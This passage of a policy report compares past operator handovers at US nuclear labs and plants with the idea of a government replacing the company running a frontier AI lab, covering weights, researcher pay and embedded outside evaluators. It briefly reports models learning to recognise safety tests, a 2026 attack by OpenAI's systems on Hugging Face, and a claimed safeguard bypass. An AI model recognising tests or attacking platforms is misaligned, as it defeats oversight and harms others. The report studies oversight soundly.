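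A new operator has much more reason to draw up such a list than one whose contract is extended, because it doesn't want to be blamed for its predecessor's faults. But the list did not fix anything by itself. In October 2006, less than five months after the handover, local police found more than 1,000 pages of classified documents from the laboratory. The university later paid $2.8 million to settle the resulting penalty, Fox News reported.

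The fee rose steeply. NNSA paid the university $5.8 million for its last eight months as sole operator, according to NNSA's *FY2006 Appraisal of The University of California and Los Alamos National Laboratory*. That is a rate of $8.7 million a year. The new fee was about $60 million a year, or roughly 3 percent of the laboratory's $2 billion budget. NNSA said it had raised the fee to attract industrial bidders, according to the National Research Council's *Managing for High-Quality Science and Engineering at the NNSA National Security Laboratories* (2013). The inspector general valued the whole contract at about $13.4 billion, so the $512 million over seven years that some newspapers gave as its value must be the maximum fee.

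The fee was only part of the extra cost. As a private company, the consortium had to pay a New Mexico tax from which the university had been exempt, and salaries and retirement benefits also cost more. The consortium expected its expenses to exceed the university's by about $176 million, though the auditors did not say over what period. The National Research Council estimated that the new contracts added around $100 million a year to costs at Los Alamos and about the same at Livermore, which had made a similar change. The department did not increase the Los Alamos budget to cover this, so the laboratory had to find the money through attrition, reassigning staff, and cutting travel, equipment and subcontracts.

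Pensions were awkward because the staff had belonged to a public university's plan. The University of California remained responsible for the pensions of people who had retired or left by the end of May 2006, while those who joined the consortium moved to its plans. At the naval laboratories, members stay in the same plan when a new operator becomes its sponsor.

The council found that the abrupt change in benefits had hurt staff, many of whom thought the new contract was bad for them, but it did not find that they left in large numbers. A senior scientist put attrition at Los Alamos at about 4 percent a year, not far above the voluntary departure rate Bechtel reported at Bettis in 2008. Critics also feared that managers would neglect good science to pursue the larger fee, but nobody gave the council any examples when it asked for them.

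Sandia had kept the same operator while Los Alamos and Livermore changed theirs, which made it a useful comparison. Many of the most serious management problems existed at all three laboratories, and the council concluded, partly for this reason, that the new contracts had not caused them. The handover made Los Alamos more expensive and upset its staff, but probably did not damage its research, at least in the first several years.

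The consortium lost the laboratory after its unauthorized changes to waste handling led to the contamination of workers and the closure of an underground waste repository in New Mexico. NNSA cut the consortium's performance fee by 90 percent, according to POGO's *Nuclear Contractor’s Award Fee Slashed by 90 Percent*. In November 2018 a new consortium of Battelle, the Texas A&M University System and the University of California took over. Bechtel lost its place at Los Alamos a month after leaving Bettis and Knolls. The University of California has had a part in every operator since 1943. The staff had already left the university's pension plan, so the second handover presumably avoided the most painful part of the first.

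### Y-12 and Pantex

Y-12, in Tennessee, makes uranium components for nuclear weapons and supplies the uranium for naval reactor fuel. Pantex, in Texas, assembles and dismantles warheads. Both are factories rather than laboratories, and BWX Technologies managed them under separate contracts. NNSA wanted one operator for both, mainly to save money, as Naval Reactors had wanted for Bettis and Knolls.

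NNSA began planning in 2007 and in January 2013 chose Consolidated Nuclear Security, a group led by Bechtel that proposed to save $3.27 billion over ten years. Losing bidders protested three times, and GAO upheld part of the first round. The official who made the choice had assumed that every saving in every bid was feasible, including some that NNSA's evaluators had labeled "not reasonable", according to POGO's *DOE Error Causes Contracting Redo*. NNSA reviewed the bids again and chose the same company, and the later protests failed. The new operator started in July 2014, eighteen months after the award. Fluor's takeover of the naval laboratories took less than a year from the first public notice.

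GAO's *Reports on the Benefits and Costs of Competing Management and Operating Contracts* (2015) cites a 2009 policy statement in which the department had already observed that competitions were slow, disruptive and costly, and did not necessarily bring savings or a better contractor.

The fee gave the company a strong reason to cut costs. The company received about $30 million in the first year. After that it could earn $20 million to $40 million a year for performance, plus 35 percent of most savings, up from 10 percent under the previous contracts. By September 2018 it had earned about $78 million from savings. Cutting jobs could therefore raise the parent companies' income, whereas the operator of the naval laboratories receives a fixed fee under the Energy Department's contract.

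The company eliminated 270 positions in fiscal 2014, although it ran the plants for only the last three months of that year. The following year it made employees pay more toward their health care and pensions. It did not receive a share of the savings from benefits, a limit it had proposed itself.

GAO's *Analyzing Cost Savings Program Could Result in Wider Use* (2020) reports that the company had saved $515 million through fiscal 2018, about 80 percent of what it had proposed to save by then. That total counts each cut again in every year it lasts, and the new savings came to only $170 million. About $17 million of that, or a tenth, came from merging the two sites. The rest came from changes in how the sites worked, some of which two separate operators could presumably have made too. This is reason to doubt that putting Bettis and Knolls under one company saved much.

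NNSA told Congress that the competition had not disrupted work at the plants, but it based this claim largely on informal conversations with its own staff. GAO found that NNSA had not explained the basis for the claim, but did not find that the claim was false.

### The award to Fluor

In June 2020 NNSA decided not to use the remaining options in the contract to run Pantex and Y-12. The operator had repeatedly fallen short on safety and security. It was to leave at the end of September 2021, three years short of the contract's ten-year maximum, according to Exchange Monitor's *GAO Asks If Cost-Savings Methods at Pantex/Y-12 Could Work* (2020).

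NNSA did not choose a successor until November 29, 2021, two months after that date. It picked a team led by Fluor for a contract worth up to $28 billion. Losing bidders, including BWX Technologies, protested. According to Exchange Monitor, they alleged a conflict of interest involving a former NNSA employee who had joined one of the Fluor team's subcontractors. In May 2022 NNSA canceled both the award and the competition. It said that canceling would protect the integrity of the process and that each plant now needed its own operator because of the growing workload. NNSA (2022) did not say whether the alleged conflict was real.

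Fluor's team therefore never ran the plants under that contract, and NNSA had to extend the contract of the company it had decided to remove. Consolidated Nuclear Security stayed at Pantex until the end of October 2024, more than three years after its planned departure and longer than the ten years its original contract allowed. It kept Y-12 after leaving Pantex. Because NNSA had offered the plants as a package, one failed competition left both without a new operator. Naval Reactors runs the same risk in 2028 if it again offers both naval laboratories together.

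Fluor eventually came to Pantex as part of a new team with BWX Technologies, the security company SOC and the Texas A&M University System. The team took over on November 1, 2024 (Pantex, 2024). This time NNSA's terms were close to those for the naval laboratories. According to NNSA, the new operator had to offer jobs to all the employees it considered necessary except a handful of top managers, keep the same pay for those who stayed in their positions, and take over the existing benefit plans.

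### What the smoother handovers had in common

AT&T wanted to leave Sandia and General Electric wanted to leave Knolls, and later operators of Sandia and the naval laboratories lost the work when their contracts ran out. The government was not removing any of them for poor performance. Los Alamos was already in trouble before its operator changed in 2006, which is why the government held a competition, and many of the problems that seem to come from the handover existed beforehand. The naval laboratories may never have had such problems, so it would be unfair to credit the naval system with avoiding them.

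The type of employer also mattered. Sandia, Bettis and Knolls passed from one corporation to another, so the change did not take employees out of a public university's pension plan or subject the laboratory to taxes it had never paid. Y-12 and Pantex also passed between private companies, but the new operator had won the contract partly by promising savings, and nearly two-thirds of the savings it achieved came from labor. As far as the public record shows, neither Martin Marietta in 1993 nor Fluor in 2018 took over because it had promised savings.

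Sandia and the naval laboratories each had an operator with a single parent company, while consortia took over Los Alamos and the weapons plants. A single owner is easier to hold responsible. But with so few cases, the link between single ownership and smoother changes may be a coincidence, and disagreements among the consortia's members did not cause the tax bill or the protests.

Martin Marietta created a separate company to hold the contract at Sandia, where the change went smoothly. The consortia at Los Alamos and the weapons plants did the same, but those changes went less smoothly. A separate company does not guarantee that the staff keep their benefits or that the new owner leaves them alone.

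### What only the naval laboratories had

Naval Reactors directs the technical work at Bettis and Knolls itself, while NNSA relies more on the weapons laboratories' judgment about how to do their science. When Bechtel left, the same people in Washington still set the technical requirements and most of the people who carried them out kept their jobs, so a new parent company had little to reorganize.

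Martin Marietta kept Sandia's director because it wanted to, whereas the naval contracts turned continuity of management into a rule.

The transition budgets give a rough idea of how much each new operator had to do. The department expected to pay $250,000 under its own contract for the naval transition in 2018. The comparable costs were $9.8 million at Sandia in 2017, about $13 million at Los Alamos in 2006 and more than $20 million at Y-12 and Pantex. The naval figure leaves out any costs under the Navy's contract, but those are unlikely to explain a difference this large.

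However, outsiders have examined the weapons sites much more closely. Auditors and scientific panels investigated what had gone wrong at Los Alamos, and since 2013 Congress has required NNSA to report on disruption after it awards this kind of contract. No public review has examined a naval handover in the same way, so some of the apparent difference may come from uneven scrutiny. Pantex could help separate the effect of the transfer terms from that of Naval Reactors' direction, because since 2024 it has had terms much like the naval ones but no similar office directing the work.

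## Could a government replace the company running an advanced AI laboratory in the same way?

A government could probably replace the company if it already owned the laboratory and had controlled the computers, models and data from the start. It could not do this at Anthropic or OpenAI today, because those companies control most of what a new operator would need and the government is only one of their customers. It would first have to turn them into contractors. The history of Bettis and Knolls includes no example of that, because the government funded both laboratories from the beginning.

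Writers on public AI projects usually compare them with the Manhattan Project, the physics laboratory CERN or the F-35 fighter. They mostly discuss whether to start such a project, rather than how to replace the company running it. The comparison with the naval laboratories is this report's own inference from the naval record.

### Turning a private company into a contractor

Belfield (2025), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, considers outright nationalization very unlikely in the United States. Buying the leading companies at market prices would cost trillions of dollars, and seizing them would meet strong legal and political opposition. The government also has little recent experience running such businesses. Its main legal tool, the Defense Production Act, is designed to make companies fill government orders first, not to let officials run them.

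*Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?*, published in the Cairo Review in June 2026, also predicts that the companies will remain privately owned. They would become more like defense contractors, with security clearances, mandatory reporting and government priority in a crisis.

*Soft Nationalization*, a 2024 essay, called a new Manhattan Project unrealistic. A reply argued that a government alarmed enough about superintelligence would get around the legal and economic obstacles. That may be true, but the naval handovers were peaceful partly because nobody was seizing anything. A takeover in a crisis would probably come when employees were angriest and most likely to leave.

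The government has already tried to control one company without owning it. In February 2026 the Pentagon and Anthropic quarreled over Anthropic's refusal to let its models be used for mass surveillance of Americans or fully autonomous weapons. The Secretary of Defense labeled the company a supply chain risk, and President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using its technology within six months, according to the newsletter ExoBrain. By June, press reports suggested that the National Security Agency was using Anthropic's Mythos model to look for weaknesses in Chinese networks. That month the government also temporarily restricted access to Fable 5, the public version of Mythos.

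These measures could cost Anthropic customers or delay a product, but they could not put another company in charge of its laboratory.

### Proposals for public projects

Belfield proposes a partnership of the US government, its allies, and companies such as Nvidia, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic. They would pool money for very large computing clusters in the United States and train the most advanced models there, under the protection of US security agencies. The US government would make the final decisions after consulting the other members, which could withdraw if they objected.

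Belfield wants companies involved because they can share the cost and already have the chips and researchers. One leader would also find it harder to make a reckless decision in secret if the project had several members. Belfield ranks this plan above a private or purely national project on legitimacy, safety and avoiding conflict, but below a national project on security and last on feasibility.

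The plan's main model is the F-35, which Lockheed Martin develops with allied money and which Belfield admits is notorious for delays and overspending. The F-35 is a poor guide to replacing a company, because Lockheed Martin supplies an aircraft and does not run a laboratory for the government. The AI companies' right to withdraw is another difficulty. If one left and took its researchers and models, the government might have an enormous computing cluster and few people who knew how to use it. A company running a naval laboratory can also leave, but the laboratory and its staff remain.

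Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025) bases its proposal on Intelsat, the organization that countries founded to own a global satellite communications system. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means AI with the full range of human abilities. Forethought, a research group, prefers this model to a military or scientific one because AGI's uses are likely to be mainly commercial. In a comment on the paper, its author suggested that a project on this model could require strong information security of the companies it hired.

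MacAskill's January 2026 Forethought paper, *What an international project to develop AGI should look like*, tentatively favors an international project over the alternatives. A monopoly could reduce racing between developers and leave more time to deal with dangerous behavior by the models. MacAskill also says that a single project could concentrate power and reduce innovation compared with regulated private companies.

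The strongest warning comes from *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025), which examines a single project under direct government control and concludes that a careless or insecure one could harm national security more than leaving development to companies. *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025) warns that the foreign parts now available for data centers might contain hidden means of spying or sabotage. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) leaves open what would persuade companies to join such a project.

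Two less ambitious plans are closer to the naval arrangement. The Federation of American Scientists' *A National AI Laboratory to Support the Administration's AI Agenda* proposes that a private organization run a research center for the Commerce Department. It argues that the center would combine a private employer's flexibility with a public mission. The center would give technical advice on matters such as export controls, so it would be more useful for judging AI companies' work than for replacing them.

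The Energy Department announced the other plan in December 2025, according to PolicyRisk (2025). The department intends to form a consortium with companies and researchers to prepare the national laboratories' scientific data and use it to build AI models. Because the department would supply the data, it could set terms for successor companies before any company began work.

### Sites and computers

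A company that loses the contract to run Bettis or Knolls cannot take the laboratory with it, because the government owns the land and buildings. The leading AI companies control their own land, electricity supply and computing power, or rent them from larger companies. *Can You Nationalize a Frontier AI Lab?*, a 2026 essay by jhallard, a former engineer at one of these companies, compares their physical assets to those of heavy industry.

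Many of the computers belong to cloud companies, which rent out data centers. A government that replaced the AI company would need the cloud company to accept the replacement as a customer, and the cloud company might have its own views. According to The Cairo Review, press reports indicated that Amazon's cloud business had alerted officials to the problem with Fable 5.

Building a public alternative would be expensive. Belfield describes a cluster that might be possible by 2030, which would contain tens of millions of advanced chips, use as much electricity as a city of a million people, and cost hundreds of billions of dollars.

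The government might not have to own everything on the first day. A contract with an AI company could include an option to buy the computers or take over the lease, like the government's option on the Bettis airfield. The option would have to cover replacements too, because AI chips, unlike an airfield, may not still be useful after eight years.

The United States owns powerful supercomputers at its national laboratories. CSIS's *A Security Perspective on U.S. National Labs' AI Partnerships* says that two of them, El Capitan and Venado, can generate scientific data unavailable elsewhere. GZERO Media's *OpenAI strikes a scientific partnership with US National Labs* reported that OpenAI has agreed to lend its models to these laboratories. If OpenAI left, the laboratories would keep their buildings and computers but could lose OpenAI's models.

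### Weights, code and data

A model's weights are the numbers it learns in training, and anyone who has them and suitable computers can run the model. Anthropic and OpenAI own the weights of their main models and the code for training and testing them, and a new operator would need both the weights and the code.

The files would be easy to copy but might be hard to use. jhallard argues that improvements designed for one company's models may not fit another's, and that much of the most valuable knowledge is not written down. jhallard also estimates that a model the government obtained would fall behind the best models within three months.

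It would also be hard to verify that the old operator had not kept a copy of the model's weights. When Bechtel's naval contract ended, it could not keep enriched uranium, which inspectors can weigh and count. But if a company copied the weights, nothing would be missing afterwards. The comment on the Intelsat proposal suggests giving encrypted pieces of the weights to different members, so that no member holds them all. This would protect stored copies, but whoever runs the model needs the complete weights while running it.

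Naval operators could use laboratory data only for work under the contract, unless they had permission to use it for other purposes. AI companies, however, use their customers' questions and corrections to improve the next model. If the customers stayed with the departing company, the new operator would inherit the existing data but receive no more from them.

The Energy Department's data is easier to control. The Foundation for American Innovation's *A Response to Partnerships for Transformational Artificial Intelligence Models* recommends export controls on access to models trained on that data. A naval-style rule would go further by forbidding the operator to use the data, or a model trained on it, for its other customers.

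### What happens to a researcher's pay?

The naval laboratories keep their staff when the operating company changes, because each new operator has to offer everyone a job at the same base pay. jhallard describes a very different labor market in AI, where the best researchers can move freely between companies, partly because California does not enforce agreements that stop employees from joining a competitor. Some are already so rich that another million dollars matters less to them than the work and its purpose.

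Suppose a researcher earns $5 million a year, with $500,000 in salary and $4.5 million in company shares. These invented figures are high but not absurd, since Meta has offered some researchers tens of millions of dollars, according to jhallard. Under the 2008 naval contract, the contracting officer had to approve pay decisions for anyone earning more than $115,000 a year in total. The researcher earns 43 times that amount, and almost as much as the $5.3 million fee the Energy Department paid Fluor for its first year at both laboratories.

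An official could approve the salary, or the government could raise the threshold. The shares are harder to replace because they are valuable only if the company can profit from AI. At Fluor's rate of about 0.3 percent of expected cost, an operator would earn $150 million a year from a $50 billion AI program. If investors valued the operator at 25 times its fees, it would be worth $3.75 billion. Anthropic planned to sell shares to the public in 2026 at a valuation above $2 trillion, according to *应对AI风险，Anthropic向外部AI监督机构开放类员工访问权限* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网.

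Researchers could also lose shares they have not yet received if the operator changed. Suppose the researcher has been promised another $9 million in shares for staying two more years. The naval rules on base pay and benefits would not replace those shares. Paying 300 such researchers in cash instead would cost $2.7 billion, more than the Energy Department requested for all of its Naval Reactors work in fiscal 2027.

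The government could instead let employees keep their shares in the old company. But they would then advise the government while owning part of a business that might compete with the laboratory. GAO dismissed a similar worry about Bechtel's bonuses in 1998, but an AI researcher with one good idea might affect a company's profits far more than a Bettis manager could.

Cash payments and access to the largest computers would probably keep some people, but they would not keep a researcher who objected to what the government wanted to build. The Cairo Review describes the same problem in China, where the state has more power over companies but could still damage a laboratory by driving away its best people.

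### Who could judge the work?

Yang's *How Hyman Rickover Built the Nuclear Navy* credits much of the naval program's success to the technical competence and authority of Naval Reactors.

No US office has a similar role at the leading AI companies. The government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tests models by agreement with the companies. Under an executive order of June 2026, companies can also choose to let officials examine new models for up to 30 days before release. The Cairo Review describes the government as an evaluator and early user, not an owner or operator.

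The dispute over Fable 5 showed how unsettled this arrangement was. The government believed that someone had found a way around the model's safeguards, but Anthropic said in its statement that the government had given no specific evidence. Several agencies and a cloud company seem to have worked out what to do as they went along. An office like Naval Reactors would already have had its own engineers in the laboratory, and it would have been clear who could stop the release.

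### Outside evaluators at Anthropic and OpenAI

The closest thing to resident government engineers at the AI companies is a small group of outside evaluators. In September 2026, Anthropic committed to giving outside evaluators access like that of its employees. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced models, had begun work under this arrangement. Six METR staff have company laptops, office space and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk teams. Anthropic does not pay METR for this work.

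Anthropic cannot veto METR's reports, but it can require redactions in categories fixed in advance, including customer data and details of model design. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified, according to *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (Сизов, 2026), a Ukrainian news report.

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, made a similar promise that September. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published in November, announced narrower agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. METR will look for misbehavior in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a form of training in which a model learns from rewards. Goodfire will examine what happens inside the models, mainly for OpenAI's own researchers. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026)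 welcomed the choice of groups but concluded that the program fell short of Altman's promise.

Apollo Research gives its terms in *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), and they also appear in Mowshowitz's account. Transluce gives its terms in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* and states there that its access is not comparable to an employee's.

| | Naval Reactors' engineers | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
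|---|---|---|---|---|
| Size and length | About 300 in 1991, permanent | Six people, ongoing | Six people, four months | Six weeks, from early December 2026 |
| Access | Laboratory staff, audits and reviews of mishaps | Similar to Anthropic's risk teams | Selected models and training records, approved employees | A handful of models, selected tests and records |
| Authority over the work | Naval Reactors approves plans and spending | None announced | None announced | None; OpenAI decides on requests for more access |
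| Publication | Much of the work is classified | No company veto, but redactions in set categories | OpenAI may request redactions and must confirm what employees said, unless Apollo can establish it independently | OpenAI may request redactions; no results on internal-only models |

In 1991 Naval Reactors had about one engineer for every sixteen people at the two laboratories. At that ratio, METR's six people could cover a company of about 96 people. The comparison is a little unfair, because METR assesses risks and does not have to approve every design, but the ratio gives some idea of how much supervision the Navy thought it needed.

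The larger difference is authority. Anthropic compares its evaluators to the government examiners who work inside large banks. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) rejects the comparison because Anthropic can withdraw any authority it gives METR. It also argues that METR has too few staff and is too close to Anthropic socially. METR has acknowledged that some of its employees have strong social ties to people at AI companies.

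Rickover's engineers could telephone the laboratories' engineers without asking the companies' managers. Apollo, by contrast, must involve OpenAI before having a substantive discussion with an employee the company hasn't approved in advance, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). None of the evaluators can read OpenAI's internal messages. OpenAI replied that the evaluators can ask to talk to other employees and that it expects to deepen its relationships with them over time.

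Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) similarly argues for early access. Evaluators who test only the finished model can miss dangers that arise during training or while the company uses the model internally. Apollo argues that such testing could not have caught the problem behind the July 2026 attack by OpenAI's systems on the AI platform Hugging Face.

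The evaluators do have one advantage over Naval Reactors, because they can disagree with a company in public. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risks from Anthropic's July models were low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold for automated research. Outsiders seldom hear of such disagreements between Naval Reactors and Fluor.

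However, outsiders cannot fully check METR's reasoning. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, to keep it from helping competitors. For that assessment, Anthropic could redact anything not already public, a broader right than the one it announced in October. METR could publish its main conclusions about risk and disclose that Anthropic had made redactions.

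A government office could solve part of this problem, because it could see the secret evidence and act on it without publishing it. It could also hire people with METR's skills. The evaluators' current agreements give them useful experience of the companies they are judging, but they depend on those companies for access.

### Other customers

The government is the only buyer of naval reactors, but AI companies sell to businesses and the public around the world. Withdrawing government contracts would therefore put less pressure on an AI company, because a company with many other customers can survive the loss.

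Commercial sales also attract the investment that pays for new models. Belfield thinks companies would willingly join a public project only if they could profit from advanced AI. That condition conflicts with the naval method of paying a small fixed fee.

A government could try to separate the laboratory from the company's commercial business by paying one subsidiary a fixed fee to run a public laboratory while the parent company sold ordinary AI elsewhere. The parent would want the laboratory's discoveries for its products, so the rules on data, staff transfers and independent advice would have to be much stricter than the naval ones. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) proposes a smaller step toward the naval system, in which the government would help pay for security measures that mainly protect the country. Reimbursing those costs would not require the government to control the whole company.

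### Who would bid?

More companies could currently take over an advanced AI laboratory than could take over the naval laboratories, which attracted only two bidders in 2018. jhallard counts OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and perhaps xAI as leading developers.

Unlike Fluor, though, each of these companies has its own models and ideas about how to build the next one. Whichever one won the contract might try to replace the laboratory's methods with its own, much as General Electric wanted Knolls to build its breeder reactor. A company that mainly manages government sites would be less biased, but it would depend almost entirely on the existing staff.

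A national monopoly could also leave no competitor able to replace its operator. The paper on a centralized AGI project explains how a government could take so much computing power that nobody else could train leading models. That might slow a dangerous race, as MacAskill hopes, but after a few years no other company would have recent experience of the work. The government could reduce this risk by keeping two laboratories under different companies, as Rickover did, but it would then lose some of the benefit of a single project.

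### The case for trying it

The best reason to think the naval method could work is that AI research may come to depend on fewer people. jhallard's essay mostly warns against government pressure on AI companies, but it includes this counterargument. A company that needs 200 irreplaceable researchers can fall apart if they object to a takeover. If AI systems do most of the research, directed by 15 executives, the company will look "a lot more like a defense contractor", which governments know how to deal with.

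This suggests that automation could make an AI laboratory easier to transfer than Bettis. If the government owned the models doing the research, they would stay when the company changed. The new company would have to keep a small group of people who understood them, but that would cost much less than buying out thousands of employees' shares.

The government would not need to set up the whole naval system at once, since that system took decades to develop. A public laboratory could begin with an option to buy its computers, ownership of its new models and a requirement that the company help its successor. The government could get these terms much more easily before a company starts work than after it has become indispensable.

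### Speed and safety knowledge

The strongest objection is that AI changes too fast. More than ten months passed between the first known notice of the 2018 naval competition and Fluor's takeover. By jhallard's estimate, the leading American companies were only about seven months ahead of their Chinese competitors in early 2026. Work would continue during a competition, so the government would not lose the whole ten months, but even a modest slowdown could use up much of that lead. A company expecting to lose might also put its best ideas into its commercial products.

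Naval Reactors has time to recover from a bad handover because submarine reactor plants take many years to design. An AI laboratory might train several new models in the same period. The government could shorten the competition for the contract by approving possible successors in advance, but the winner would still need time to understand the laboratory's current work.

The staff most likely to leave may also have the knowledge most important for safety. jhallard imagines a struggle between the government and Anthropic in which senior alignment researchers, who work on making models behave as intended, leave first. In this scenario, they have both the convictions and the money to resign. They would know which warning signs had been false alarms and which tests a model had learned to recognize.

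Much of that knowledge would be hard to write down for the next operator. METR found that much of the redacted evidence it saw at Anthropic had several plausible interpretations, and that both its researchers and Anthropic's were very uncertain. A new team could receive every document and still not know how the old team had weighed the evidence.

Replacing a company's operator could make it safer if the new one notices faults that the old one had become used to, as the incoming team did at Los Alamos. This is more likely if the two teams overlap for several months and the government's own experts stay throughout. Evaluators could also help, since they work for neither company. But Apollo's four months at OpenAI and Transluce's six weeks are probably too short for evaluators to pass much of the laboratory's experience on to a new operator.
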